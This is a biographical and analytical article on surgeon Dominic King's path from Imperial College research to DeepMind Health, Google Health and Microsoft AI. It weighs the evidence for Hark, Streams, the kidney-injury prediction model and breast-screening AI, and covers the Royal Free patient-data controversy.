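# Dominic King: from surgeon to head of health at Microsoft AI

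## Surgery, behavioural research and design at Imperial College London

Dominic King is a British academic surgeon who left hospital medicine for the technology industry in 2016 and has been vice president of health at Microsoft AI since 2024. Before 2016 he worked at Imperial College London and at St Mary's, a closely linked hospital in Paddington. There he trained in general surgery, took a doctorate in behavioural economics (which combines psychology and economics to explain how people make choices) and helped to build a phone app for hospital staff. He left medicine as a result of the app's sale to Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London.

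His main posts were:

- 2007: surgical trainee at St Mary's Hospital
- 2010: clinical lecturer in surgery at Imperial
- Early 2016: senior clinician scientist at DeepMind, then leader of its health group, DeepMind Health; honorary clinical lecturer at Imperial from this point on
- From 2019: UK lead of Google Health, once DeepMind Health had moved into it
- After Google: head of a clinical technology group at UnitedHealth Group in the United States
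- 2024: vice president of health at Microsoft AI

A clinical lecturer in Britain is a doctor who splits the working week between specialist training in a hospital and research at a university. An honorary lecturer has a university title and affiliation but no salary, so King's present title at Imperial doesn't show how much he still does there. An NHS trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals in England's National Health Service and is legally responsible for its patients' records. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs St Mary's, is separate from the university, although many people work for both.

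### Training

King took his medical degree at the universities of St Andrews and Manchester and his master's and doctorate at Imperial, according to his profile at The King's Fund, a health policy charity. A shorter profile at the World Economic Forum is consistent with this, but King probably supplied both, and there are few other sources for his degrees. His published work from these years is much easier to check.

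King told Doctorpreneurs, a website for medics interested in start-ups, that in 2007 he won a placement under Ara Darzi, a professor of surgery who was then also a government health minister. In an older profile at Imperial College London, King writes that Darzi and Paul Dolan, an economist at the London School of Economics, jointly supervised his doctorate on uses of behavioural research in health policy. In 2010 King was a specialty registrar, a surgeon still in specialist training. He gave up his full-time post as a clinical lecturer in 2016.

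### MINDSPACE

In 2009 Gus O'Donnell, the head of the civil service, asked for a review of what behavioural research could offer policy makers, and the Cabinet Office commissioned the Institute for Government, a London think tank, to write it. King, the only doctor in the group, wrote the resulting report, *MINDSPACE* (2010), with Dolan, the Imperial psychologist Ivo Vlaev, and Michael Hallsworth and David Halpern of the institute. They listed their names alphabetically and called the work a joint effort, so outsiders can't separate King's contribution from the others'.

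MINDSPACE argues that governments mostly try to change minds with information, fines and rewards, but much behaviour is automatic and responds to the setting in which people decide. It condenses the research into a checklist of nine influences, whose initials spell the title.

| Influence | What the authors meant | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People weigh information by who brings it | Health educators changed behaviour more than teachers did |
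| Incentives | Losses weigh more than equal gains | Dieters lost weight when they stood to forfeit a deposit |
| Norms | People do what others do | 49.3% of hotel guests reused towels when a sign told them earlier guests in the room had, against 35.1% with an environmental appeal |
| Defaults | People accept the pre-set option | Ventilators pre-set to give smaller breaths |
| Salience | Novel and relevant things catch attention | A 20% chance of survival sounds different from an 80% chance of death |
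| Priming | Cues outside awareness alter behaviour | People kept a canteen table cleaner when they could smell cleaning fluid |
| Affect | Emotions drive action | A Ghanaian campaign built on disgust raised the use of soap |
| Commitment | People try to keep public promises | 81% of walkers who signed a contract met their goal, against 31% of those who did not |
| Ego | People act so as to think well of themselves | Medical staff overrate how well they cope with fatigue, which argues for strict limits on hours |

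The most striking hospital example involves ventilators, where doctors choose how much air the machine blows into a patient's lungs, and too much injures them. When researchers changed the default to a lower volume, mortality fell by 25% and they stopped the trial early. This is weaker evidence about defaults than it looks, because the fall in deaths measures the effect of smaller breaths on the lungs. Measuring how strongly a default influences doctors would require knowing how many would have chosen the lower volume anyway and how many overrode it.

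King has often described the checklist as the initial operating framework of the Behavioural Insights Team, the unit that David Cameron's government set up to apply such research. That description is reasonably accurate. Some of the team's members had worked at the think tank, and the team says the report helped make the case for creating it and still uses the nine influences as a framework.

Of the nine effects, priming has held up worst. In 2010 King and his co-authors called priming effects "real and robust", citing experiments in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age, or did better at a quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. They conceded that nobody knew which of the thousands of cues in daily life mattered, and that many of the nine effects might not last or might not carry over from one setting to another. King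 later co-wrote a trial of priming in a hospital, and another team later tested whether such effects last and carry over between settings.

### Two experiments on hospital staff

*"Priming" Hand Hygiene Compliance in Clinical Environments* (King, Vlaev and colleagues, 2016) reported a randomised trial at the entrance to a surgical intensive care unit in Miami. Two trained observers noted whether staff and visitors used the hand gel dispenser on the way in. Some people were exposed to a clean citrus smell, others to a photograph of a pair of eyes above the dispenser, and the control group to neither.

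The group sizes come from Warwick Business School's *eyes and citrus smell could help cut hospital infections*, a press summary from Vlaev's later employer. Of 120 people in the control group, 18 cleaned their hands, or 15.0%. With the citrus smell it was 75 of 160, or 46.9%. That is a gain of 32 percentage points, roughly one extra pair of clean hands for every three people through the door. Another 124 people saw eyes. A man's eyes brought the rate to 33.3%, while a woman's left it at 10.0%, which was statistically no different from the control group. (The press summary has the male eyes producing "a third more" hand-washing and the smell almost 50% more. Those figures are the rates themselves. The smell in fact tripled hand-cleaning and the male eyes more than doubled it.)

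The result for the smell was very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for the male eyes was less certain. Its p-value was about 0.038, but a cautious threshold for three comparisons against one control group would be about 0.017. The failure of the female eyes also fits poorly with the theory that people behave better when they feel watched. Vlaev suggested that the man in the photograph may simply have looked angry. The experiment was also limited to one unit and a short period, with cues that were new to everyone.

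Schmidtke, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *A Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial of Priming Interventions to Increase Hand Hygiene*, tested the same two cues on four wards of a British hospital. Vlaev and David Birnbach, both from the Miami team, were co-authors. Each ward spent six weeks under each of four conditions, in random order, with a week's break between them. Across 9,811 observations, gel use was 11.9% with no cue, 11.0% with the smell, 12.7% with the eyes and 7.8% with both together. In the pre-planned analysis, each cue alone did worse than no cue, but that analysis used only the first six weeks, when each ward had a different condition, so it could not separate the effects of the cues from existing differences between the wards. When the team used all the data, they found no significant difference in gel use between either cue alone and no cue.

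The idea still has some support. For *Olfactory Cues and Patient Safety Behavior in Virtual Reality Medical Simulation* (2026), Junga, Kockwelp and colleagues dabbed real disinfectant on the headsets of medical students who were examining a virtual patient. Of the 52 students who could smell it, 38.5% disinfected their hands, against 18.6% of the 43 who could not. The confidence interval on that difference runs from almost no effect to a very large one, and the smell made no clear difference to the use of gloves. A smell may well prompt people for an hour or so in an unfamiliar setting. But a hospital would be paying for an effect that lasts several weeks on a working ward, and the best evidence is against that.

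King's other experiment of this kind relied much less on unconscious cues. He wrote in an article for the Behavioural Insights Team that more than one in 15 prescriptions in British hospitals contained an error. Lessons for doctors had done little to help. His group redesigned the paper chart on which doctors order drugs. They gave more prominence to the boxes that doctors tend to skip, set defaults for how long a course of antibiotics should last, added a short checklist and printed an example of a properly written prescription.

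They then asked junior doctors at St Mary's to prescribe for an invented patient, half of them on the old chart and half on the new. Doctors gave a correct dose in all 164 orders on the new chart and in 166 of 174 on the old one. They printed their names in 163 of the new orders and none of the old ones, and gave a contact number in 84% of the new orders and 32% of the old. The gap in names is so large that a clearly marked space for the name probably explains it, without any psychological effect. The test was also smaller than the counts suggest, because the 338 orders came from only 29 doctors. Still, illegible or anonymous prescriptions are a hazard, and a better form is a cheap remedy. The simulation could not show whether the chart reduced harm to actual patients.

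### The HELIX Centre and the ambulance

Designers from the HELIX Centre had turned the research behind the chart into a layout. Imperial and the Royal College of Art, a postgraduate art and design university in London, launched the centre at a reception in the House of Lords on 28 November 2013. The Royal College of Art (2013) described it as Europe's first dedicated centre for healthcare design, with a focus on cheap designs that have a large effect. The studio opened a little later. On the day of the launch, Times Higher Education's *Helix Centre* (2013) described it as "soon to open" at St Mary's, and in December 2014 McClelland (2014) wrote in *Helix* that it had been formed less than a year earlier.

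King calls himself a co-founder of the centre. Imperial College London's *IGHI & the Royal College of Art set to re-design healthcare* lists the co-directors at the launch as Darzi and Paul Thompson, the head of the Royal College of Art. The centre's own title for King, founding clinical lead, is probably more exact and still describes a substantial role.

The design studio was put inside a hospital so that designers could watch the work before proposing anything. For one project they followed junior doctors through night shifts, when a few doctors cover many wards, and saw how messages reached them and what happened to the list of jobs. Early products included a phone app to help young children manage their asthma, which the centre exhibited at the London Design Festival, according to Science Business' *London Design Festival showcases healthcare design hub at Imperial*.

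The two institutions had worked together before, on a new interior for London's ambulances. King's list of awards at Imperial College London includes the transport category of the 2012 Designs of the Year, for the emergency ambulance. He describes himself only as a member of the winning team, which seems right, since Gianpaolo Fusari, an industrial designer then at the Royal College of Art, led the design work, according to Helix Centre's *The Helix team*.

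### Hark

The night-shift project contributed to Hark, the app that made King's career in technology. Hark was designed to address the problems with hospital pagers, which beep and show an extension number. The doctor has to find a phone and ring back to learn which patient is ill and how urgent the problem is, and the pager may beep again in the meantime. In Imperial College London's *Researchers and Google DeepMind collaborate on app to support busy medics*, King described doctors with paper lists of dozens of tasks and no sound way of ranking them. Research by his group had found that up to half of the patients at risk of serious deterioration received effective care late, mainly because of poor communication.

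With Hark, a nurse picked a patient, and the app filled in a form with the patient's details, recent vital signs and test results from the hospital's electronic records. The nurse added the task, chose a colleague and set a time limit. The request appeared on the colleague's phone, and the app notified the nurse once the colleague had opened it. The colleague could then accept the task, pass it on or ask a question, and the app recorded every step.

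*Interprofessional Communication of Clinicians Using a Mobile Phone App* (Patel, Johnston and colleagues, 2016, co-written with King and Darzi) is the main published test of Hark, and it is small. Thirteen nurses and nine junior doctors each used both Hark and a pager, two weeks apart, to send or receive messages about six invented patients. The researchers scored the nurses' referrals for completeness and clarity on a 25-item scale. The median score was 118 with Hark and 77 with a pager, a large and statistically significant difference. Part of the difference follows from the design, because a form that fills in half the answers and requires the rest will produce fuller referrals. But the form was meant to do this, and the improvement would matter if it also occurred on a ward.

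The publicity for Hark overstated the evidence on its speed. Doctors took 86.6 seconds on average to respond with Hark and 136.5 with a pager, so Hark was 37% faster. Imperial's announcement gave that percentage as early data from a pilot, but Helix Centre's *Hark* says tests "prove" that Hark is 37% quicker. The tests do not prove this, because with nine doctors and widely varying times, the difference was not statistically significant. The measurements also differed, because timing stopped when the doctor opened the message in Hark but, with a pager, only when the doctor rang back. For messages that needed an immediate response, Hark was slower on average (126.0 seconds against 80.6), though that difference could be chance too. Patel and colleagues acknowledged most of this, claimed only that Hark caused no extra delay, and called for a trial on real wards.

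Imperial says Hark took about five years to develop, so it was older than the HELIX Centre. The National Institute for Health Research, a public funder, paid for the work. Hark was owned by an Imperial spin-off company that King and Darzi had founded. They probably founded it in 2013, the year King's Imperial profile gives for an unnamed commercial spin-off. King told Doctorpreneurs that he had struggled to get the app into NHS hospitals. In late 2015 he emailed Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was interested in healthcare, and Suleyman offered him a job.

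King's profile at the King's Fund gives 2015 as the year of the sale, while his current page at Imperial College London gives 2016. The later year is almost certainly right. DeepMind (2016) announced its health division on 24 February 2016 and named Hark as one of its early projects. Business Insider's *Google's London AI powerhouse has set up a new healthcare division* (2016) reported its purchase for an undisclosed sum the next day. If King first wrote to Suleyman in late 2015, a sale that year would have had to be completed within weeks.

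Hark contained no artificial intelligence when DeepMind bought it. The Next Web's *Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016) reported that DeepMind had acknowledged this and said clinicians would lead any decision to introduce machine learning. DeepMind planned to merge Hark's task list into Streams, its own app for alerting hospital staff to patients at risk, and King joined DeepMind as part of the move.

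## DeepMind Health: bringing an app and AI research into hospitals

DeepMind Health had about 15 staff when it launched in February 2016. King was one of two doctors employed to guide research and development, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the blogger pbokelly (2016) in *Google's DeepMind Forms Health Unit to Build Medical Software*. In its launch statement, which had little to do with AI, DeepMind promised tools that nurses and doctors would help design, that would work with hospitals' existing computer systems, and that would shift effort from reacting to illness towards preventing it.

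Suleyman later wrote that DeepMind considered food distribution, drones and drug discovery before choosing healthcare. It began with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because the condition is serious and hard to prevent and because he thought what DeepMind learned would apply to other illnesses. His account is in the first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outsiders he invited to scrutinise the work.

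The group's AI research ran separately from its app. The group applied machine learning to eye scans with Moorfields Eye Hospital, to radiotherapy planning with University College London Hospitals and, from late 2017, to mammograms (breast X-rays). King, who had worked as a breast cancer surgeon, told Doctorpreneurs he was particularly glad about the mammogram project.

The two men's job titles and signatures roughly show how they split the work. Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, made the agreements with hospitals and chose the outside reviewers. King was clinical lead, responsible for making sure that clinicians and patients shaped the products and that sound evidence supported them. By 2018 the team had nine full-time clinicians.

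King still had that title on 3 April 2018, when Doctorpreneurs (2018) published his interview. In June he alone signed the group's reply to its reviewers. In November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and Telecare Aware's *UK’s DeepMind loses Streams, health projects to Google Health* reported that King would "continue" to head the health team. He therefore probably took charge of the team in the spring or summer of 2018.

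### How Streams worked

Acute kidney injury has few early symptoms. It usually shows up as a rise in creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. At the Royal Free Hospital in north London, doctors used to check blood results in batches on desktop computers, often at the end of the day. Laboratory staff phoned the ward if a result looked bad, and ward doctors paged a kidney specialist if they wanted one.

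With Streams, the sequence was:

1. The laboratory released a creatinine result, and Streams picked it up at once.
2. Streams applied an algorithm that NHS England already required hospitals to use. This compared the result with the patient's earlier ones and graded any injury from stage 1 to stage 3.
3. The app filtered out children and some patients already under specialist care, then sent an alert to iPhones. Kidney doctors received every alert. Nurses who specialise in deteriorating patients received only stages 2 and 3.
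4. The specialist saw a graph of the patient's kidney function, past diagnoses and any dangerous complication, such as high potassium, and decided whom to see first. Patients in immediate danger came first, and the suggested limit for everyone else was two hours.
5. After seeing the patient, the specialist filled in a standard care protocol and put it in the notes. Streams sent another alert if the injury got worse or had not recovered after 48 hours.

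Streams did not use machine learning. The NHS algorithm is a fixed set of rules that would have flagged the same patients without DeepMind. Streams changed who saw the warning, how soon, and with how much of the patient's history. The review panel said in both of its reports that the app did not use AI, though some of the press, including Telecare Aware, called it AI-powered.

DeepMind (2017) announced in February 2017 that the first version of Streams was in use, and staff were still adjusting it that spring. King told Doctorpreneurs that Streams went live in early 2016, which is probably a year too early unless he meant the pilots.

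### What changed at the Royal Free

Chris Laing, a kidney specialist who helped design the app, said in Digital Health's *Google's AI outfit focuses on health tech* that he had improved the care of over half the patients the app identified in two pilots. DeepMind reported that some nurses thought the app saved them up to two hours a day.

A team led from University College London then carried out a proper evaluation. King, Suleyman and other DeepMind staff were co-authors, so the evaluation was not independent of the company, although an outside committee reviewed the analyses. The team compared May to September 2017, when the full system was running, with May 2016 to January 2017. They also tracked Barnet General Hospital, which is in the same NHS trust but did not have Streams.

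Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, covered patients who already had a kidney injury when they reached the emergency department. Connell, Raine and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, covered those who developed one in hospital, and also looked at costs. In both groups the main outcome was recovery, meaning that creatinine had returned to within 120% of its normal level by the time the patient went home. (An odds ratio of 1 means no change.)

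| Measure | Royal Free, after Streams | Compared with Barnet |
|---|---|---|
| Cases nobody recognised, emergency patients | Fell from 12.4% to 3.3% | No Barnet figures |
| Median time to deal with drugs harming the kidneys, emergency patients | Fell from 207.5 to 145 minutes | No Barnet figures |
| Recovery, emergency patients | No step change (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.56 to 1.87) | No significant difference |
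| Recovery, patients already in hospital | No step change (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.58 to 1.71) | No significant difference |
| Cardiac arrests, whole hospital | Fell (odds ratio 0.55) | Also fell at Barnet; no significant difference |
| Average cost per admission, patients already in hospital | Fell by £2,323 | Fell by £2,123 more than at Barnet |

Specialists looked at alerts after a median of 11.5 minutes for emergency patients and 14 minutes for the others. These times can't be compared with the old system's, because nobody had timed it in the same way.

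The best result for Streams was the improvement in recognising kidney injury. Unrecognised cases fell from 33 of 266 to 8 of 242, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers counted an injury as recognised once somebody had written it in the notes, and under the new system specialists added a kidney-injury form to the notes. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping. The researchers also didn't compare the Royal Free with Barnet on this measure, so other changes at the Royal Free could have contributed.

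The £2,123 saving is uncertain, with a 95% interval of £222 to £4,024, and it excludes the cost of the technology. A second analysis using a longer baseline gave £1,631, and the team concluded that Streams would save money only if it cost less than about £1,600 per patient stay. They could not say where the saving came from. No single component of cost fell significantly, and patients who developed the injury in hospital stayed longer at both hospitals after the launch.

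The central result is that patients did not recover more often. Connell and colleagues suggested several reasons. Creatinine rises hours or even days after the damage, so even a fast alert may come late. Care at the Royal Free was already good. Before Streams, 15.0% of its emergency patients died within 30 days, compared with 18.1% of kidney-injury patients nationally. Barnet was running its own improvement projects. The full system had also been in place for only 18 weeks at one hospital, too short a time to rule out a modest benefit. Because the app came with a response team and a care protocol, the study could not isolate the app's effect.

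Staff mostly liked the app. A researcher interviewed 19 people, 16 of them from the team that received the alerts, for *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)* (Connell, Black and colleagues, 2019). One kidney doctor thought that having results on a phone saved at least a couple of hours a day, similar to the nurses' earlier estimate, but nobody measured the time saved. Others complained of extra work, "nonsense alerts" from the NHS algorithm and not knowing who was responsible for a patient after an alert. The numbers give some support to the complaint about alerts. During the 18 weeks, the Royal Free had 2,254 alerts, from which doctors confirmed 919 episodes of kidney injury, though some of the rest may have been repeat alerts for the same patient.

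King's job was to make sure good evidence backed the product, and he did that fairly well. His group took part in a study with a comparison hospital and co-authored its disappointing findings. But the company had advertised that the product saved nurses two hours well before it had any of these results.

### The dispute over patients' records

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free in July 2015, after doctors there approached it. medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, dates the information-sharing agreement to 29 September and notes that DeepMind's co-founder and head of applied AI, Suleyman, signed it for Google. In October and November the trust sent DeepMind identifiable information on 1.6 million patients, going back five years, so that DeepMind could test Streams.

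King did not join until early 2016, so he almost certainly had no part in the decision to take the records. He was there for the later testing and the public launch of Streams, and medConfidential found no evidence that anyone mentioned the bulk transfer at the launch. Most people learned of it in April 2016, when New Scientist reported on the agreement.

The trust's legal justification for the transfer to DeepMind was "direct care". NHS staff treating a patient can normally share information with one another without asking each time, because the patient is assumed to expect it and to have implicitly agreed. Old records were useful because the NHS algorithm needs an earlier creatinine result for comparison, and nobody knows in advance who will fall ill. But the purpose in 2015 was to test software, and most of the 1.6 million people were not having treatment that depended on it.

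Critics also doubted that the test needed real patients' records. medConfidential argued that there were already ways to test hospital software without confidential records and that DeepMind had used none of them. DeepMind later built a large set of simulated hospital data for testing, which suggests the critics had a point.

The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in Britain, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The announcement, reproduced in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), said that the trust had not adequately told patients how it would use their data. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the commissioner rejected direct care and implied consent as a basis for the testing. Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free*, a law firm's summary,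 lists further failings:

- The trust had not shown that testing the app's safety required 1.6 million records.
- Patients who did not know about the testing could not object to it.
- The written agreement with DeepMind was deficient.
- Nobody had assessed the risks to privacy before the project started.

The commissioner ruled against the trust alone, accepting that DeepMind was a "processor". In data protection law, a "controller" decides what happens to personal data and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. The trust signed an undertaking to put things right. The commissioner imposed no fine, and the hospital could keep using Streams, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains.

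DeepMind replied the same day. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, pointed out that the findings concerned the Royal Free and that nobody had questioned the security of the data. They conceded that DeepMind had underestimated how complex the NHS and its rules on patient data were, and had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians without seeing that it also had to be accountable to patients and the public. They wrote, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." They called it a mistake not to have publicised the work in 2015 and said that the first agreement should have been more detailed. By then DeepMind had replaced that agreement and begun publishing its contracts.

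This was a better apology than companies usually make, but it was mainly about communication and paperwork, and in it DeepMind did not concede that it should have refused the records or asked for fewer. King publicly accepted the criticism by signing the reply, though his signature does not show how much of the reply he wrote.

The legal position remained unsettled even after the law firm Linklaters audited the hospital's use of Streams in 2018 and judged it lawful, with some improvements needed. That August the Information Commissioner's Office asked Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian (an official adviser on the confidentiality of health data), about the audit's treatment of the duty of confidence, adding that her view "might be quite different" (*ICO Letter to NDG*, 2018). Caldicott had already agreed with the commissioner that the original testing lacked a proper legal basis.

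A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people, alleging misuse of private information. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). This type of claim has to succeed for every member of the group. According to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*, it failed because some of the 1.6 million had no realistic prospect of showing that they could reasonably expect privacy for the information, or that the intrusion was more than trivial. The courts did not rule that the transfer had been proper.

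### The independent reviewers

DeepMind had announced its review panel at the launch, before any public criticism. Suleyman picked the nine members, who included Richard Horton, editor of the Lancet. The members elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. They were unpaid at first, signed no secrecy agreement and had £50,000 a year to spend on experts of their choice, but they had no power to stop DeepMind's work.

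The panel's first report came out in the same week as the commissioner's ruling. The panel's lawyers advised that DeepMind had acted only as a processor and had not breached confidence. Security testers found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The panel was more worried that the original agreement with the Royal Free had been unclear, that DeepMind had done too little to explain its links with Google to the public, and that its staff did not yet appreciate how complicated hospitals were. The reviewers also doubted that Streams would transfer easily to hospitals that had not helped to design it.

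The panel declined to judge the trust's conduct, which it considered outside its remit, and so left the most serious question to the regulator. MedConfidential dismissed the panel's report as an alibi for the company. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reported a milder criticism, that the panel needed a specialist in data protection. Still, the panel published its experts' reports and got DeepMind to make several changes, including a clearer way for doctors to respond to alerts and a warning when a phone lost its signal.

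In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles for health technology companies and praised DeepMind's work with patients. Huppert's panel was more pointed about money and ownership. It could not tell how the group meant to make a profit, and it asked what would happen to DeepMind's promises if the managers left or Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered a change. DeepMind's website said that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet the mammogram project was going to use Google's cloud storage. The panel did not think this put data at risk, but it wanted the promise explained plainly.

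King replied to this report in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He said that the business model was still in development and that hospitals' payments should depend at least partly on results. He noted that the group now had a full-time information governance manager and promised a more diverse group of patient advisers. His answer on ownership was less convincing. The panel had asked how to protect promises that were not legally binding, but King replied that DeepMind's contracts with hospitals were binding and that the company would make them clearer. Five months later he co-signed *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018), which announced the team's move to Google. The panel had identified the right risk, and neither King nor Suleyman had properly addressed it.

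### Predicting kidney injury

King's main hope for AI was that it would predict illness from medical records. In June 2019 he told a London conference that DeepMind was furthest ahead in medical imaging but that prediction excited him far more, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind health lead says AI could soon be used in predictive medicine* (2019). He called a forthcoming study with the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former service members, "the most mind-blowing piece of work" he had been involved in. He expected algorithms to be in use in the NHS and "starting to make a difference" within two years.

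On 31 July 2019, *Nature* published the study, *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot et al., 2019), which King and Suleyman co-authored. The researchers trained a neural network on the records of 703,782 patients to estimate each hospital patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours, updating the estimate as new information arrived. Unlike the algorithm in Streams, the network was meant to give a warning before creatinine had risen enough to reveal the injury.

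The model predicted 55.8% of episodes in hospital up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of those severe enough that the patient later needed dialysis. This was an impressive result for 2019, especially on the severe cases, but the model still missed nearly half of all episodes and gave two false alerts for every correct one. That many false alerts might be acceptable if doctors responded with a quick check of the patient's drugs and fluids. They would be harder to justify if the response were risky or expensive, and Royal Free staff were already complaining about needless alerts.

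Only about 6% of the patients were women, far fewer than at most hospitals, and the model performed worse for them. A hospital with as many women as men therefore could not assume it would get the same results. The researchers had also tested the model only on past records, so its warnings had not reached doctors or changed any patient's treatment.

In the Royal Free evaluation, published that same month, recovery had not measurably improved even though specialists reviewed alerts within minutes. If this was because creatinine rises too late, a warning up to two days earlier was worth trying, but a trial was needed to show whether the extra time would help. In his speech, King described the work as "still largely research", said that using it on real wards would be "much more challenging", and warned that predictions would make no difference if they reached clinicians too late.

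## Google Health and UnitedHealth Group

When King gave that speech in June 2019, his team was seven months into a move from DeepMind to Google. Hassabis and colleagues had announced the move on 13 November 2018. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, but DeepMind had its own management and signed its own contracts with hospitals. Under the plan, the Streams team would join Google Health, a division led by David Feinberg, an American doctor and hospital executive. DeepMind would return to doing only research, and the DeepMind Health name would disappear. King would continue to lead the team in London.

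### The case for the move

The argument was mainly about scale. According to the announcement, Google had already used DeepMind's research in its data centres, in Android phone batteries and in software that reads text aloud. King said he wanted Streams to become "an indispensable assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere" and that it was ready to use AI predictions, according to Guernsey Press' *Privacy concerns as Google absorbs DeepMind’s health tech unit* (2018).

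Google's earlier successes were not a very good guide to working with hospitals. Google can improve the battery life of millions of phones with one update, but each hospital has to connect an app like Streams to its own records and find staff to answer the alerts. Still, DeepMind needed help. TechCrunch reported that it was giving Streams to NHS trusts essentially free for the first five years, but someone would eventually have to sell and maintain the app, which was unusual work for a research laboratory.

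### The promise about Google

DeepMind had told patients it would keep their data away from Google. After the Royal Free's transfer of records became public in 2016, Suleyman said that DeepMind operated autonomously and that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*.

Critics reacted to the 2018 announcement within a day. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University who had studied the Royal Free agreement, called it "trust demolition". Phil Booth of medConfidential said that DeepMind's owners had got round the promise by handing Google the whole team, "data included". Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial, saw a competition problem as well as a privacy one. The independent reviewers had similarly warned that summer that DeepMind could gain "excessive monopoly power"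 because it supplied both the app and the system through which hospitals' data reached it.

DeepMind answered that patient data remained under the hospitals' strict control and that they would still make all decisions about its use. Its existing contracts stayed in force until a hospital agreed to new ones. As far as anyone has shown, all of this was true. But Suleyman had promised separation from Google, which is different from hospital control. Once the move was complete, a Google company would be handling the records, and the Royal Free was planning to put Streams on Google's cloud. A narrower version of the promise, that nobody would connect medical records to people's Google accounts, may well have been kept. There is no evidence that Google did that or used the records for advertising.

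The company also closed the independent review panel. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been designed for "DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. This was a poor reason, because the team was staying in London and the controversial data came from NHS hospitals, so a British panel could have continued to examine the British work. The spokesperson did not name a replacement. Five months earlier, in his reply to the panel's second report, King had written that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". He co-signed the announcement of the move, but it isn't known whether he had any say in ending the panel.

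Huppert, the panel's chair, was less worried than the privacy campaigners. He said he was confident that Google would handle the data judiciously because the hospitals' control "won't change", according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. His opinion deserves some weight, since he had spent more than two years examining the group and often criticised it. But his confidence depended entirely on the hospitals using their control well, which the Royal Free had failed to do in 2015.

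### Six hospitals decide

Each trust had signed its contract with DeepMind Technologies, and Google Health UK could replace it only if the trust agreed, a legal step called novation. The trust would remain the controller of its data, with a Google company as the new processor. Negotiating these changes was part of the reason the move took ten months, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google with some NHS partnerships*.

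Five of the six trusts agreed. The details are in Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019).

| NHS trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Using Streams | Transferred, with plans to extend the app to Barnet Hospital |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Using Streams | Transferred |
| Taunton and Somerset | Piloted Streams in 2018, then stopped | Transferred, with two years of the contract left |
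| Yeovil District Hospital | Assessing whether Streams would help | Declined |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on eye scans | Transferred |
| University College London Hospitals | Research on planning radiotherapy | Transferred |

Yeovil had signed a five-year contract in 2017. When it pulled out, it said Streams was "not necessary for our organisation at the current time" and did not cite privacy. It stayed in touch with Google Health about future products. Its stated reason was arguably worse news for King than a privacy objection, since better safeguards would not have changed the hospital's decision. Taunton had also tried the app and dropped it. Of the four trusts that had taken up Streams in some form, only two were using it by the time Google took over.

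King announced that the move was complete on 18 September 2019, in a post published by DeepMind (2019). He wrote that as a surgeon he had seen how much hospitals relied on pagers and clunky desktop systems, and that thousands of people died each year from avoidable conditions such as sepsis and acute kidney injury. He gave these as his reasons for joining DeepMind and continuing at Google. They are good reasons to build hospital software. His case for Google in particular was its experience in app development, data security, cloud storage and user design.

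In the post, King gave a fair account of the delay, which he attributed to giving hospitals time to ask questions and decide whether to stay. He was less candid about demand. After describing how the app was helping patients and clinicians, he said he looked forward to continuing with the Royal Free, Imperial and Taunton. He did not mention that Taunton had stopped using the app, and he left out Yeovil.

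His title was now UK lead of Google Health.

### Breast screening

The best-known research from King's time at Google appeared in *Nature* on 1 January 2020. It grew out of the mammogram project that DeepMind had started in 2017. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) tested a neural network on old mammograms from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. King was one of about 30 authors, along with Darzi and Suleyman. A copy of his January 2020 profile on Live Forever Club's *Dominic King* page lists the project among his continuing research at Imperial, but his contribution is unclear.

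Because the scans were several years old, the researchers knew which women had later had a cancer confirmed by biopsy. They could therefore score the software and the radiologists who had originally read the scans against the same answers. King (2021), in *Crossing the ‘AI chasm’*, a set of slides for a course, gives the main results:

- False positives, meaning women without cancer whom the reader would have recalled for more tests, fell by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States.
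- False negatives, meaning cancers the reader missed, fell by 2.7 points in Britain and 9.4 in the United States.

The software would have caught about three more of every 100 cancers in the British group and nine more of every 100 in the American group.

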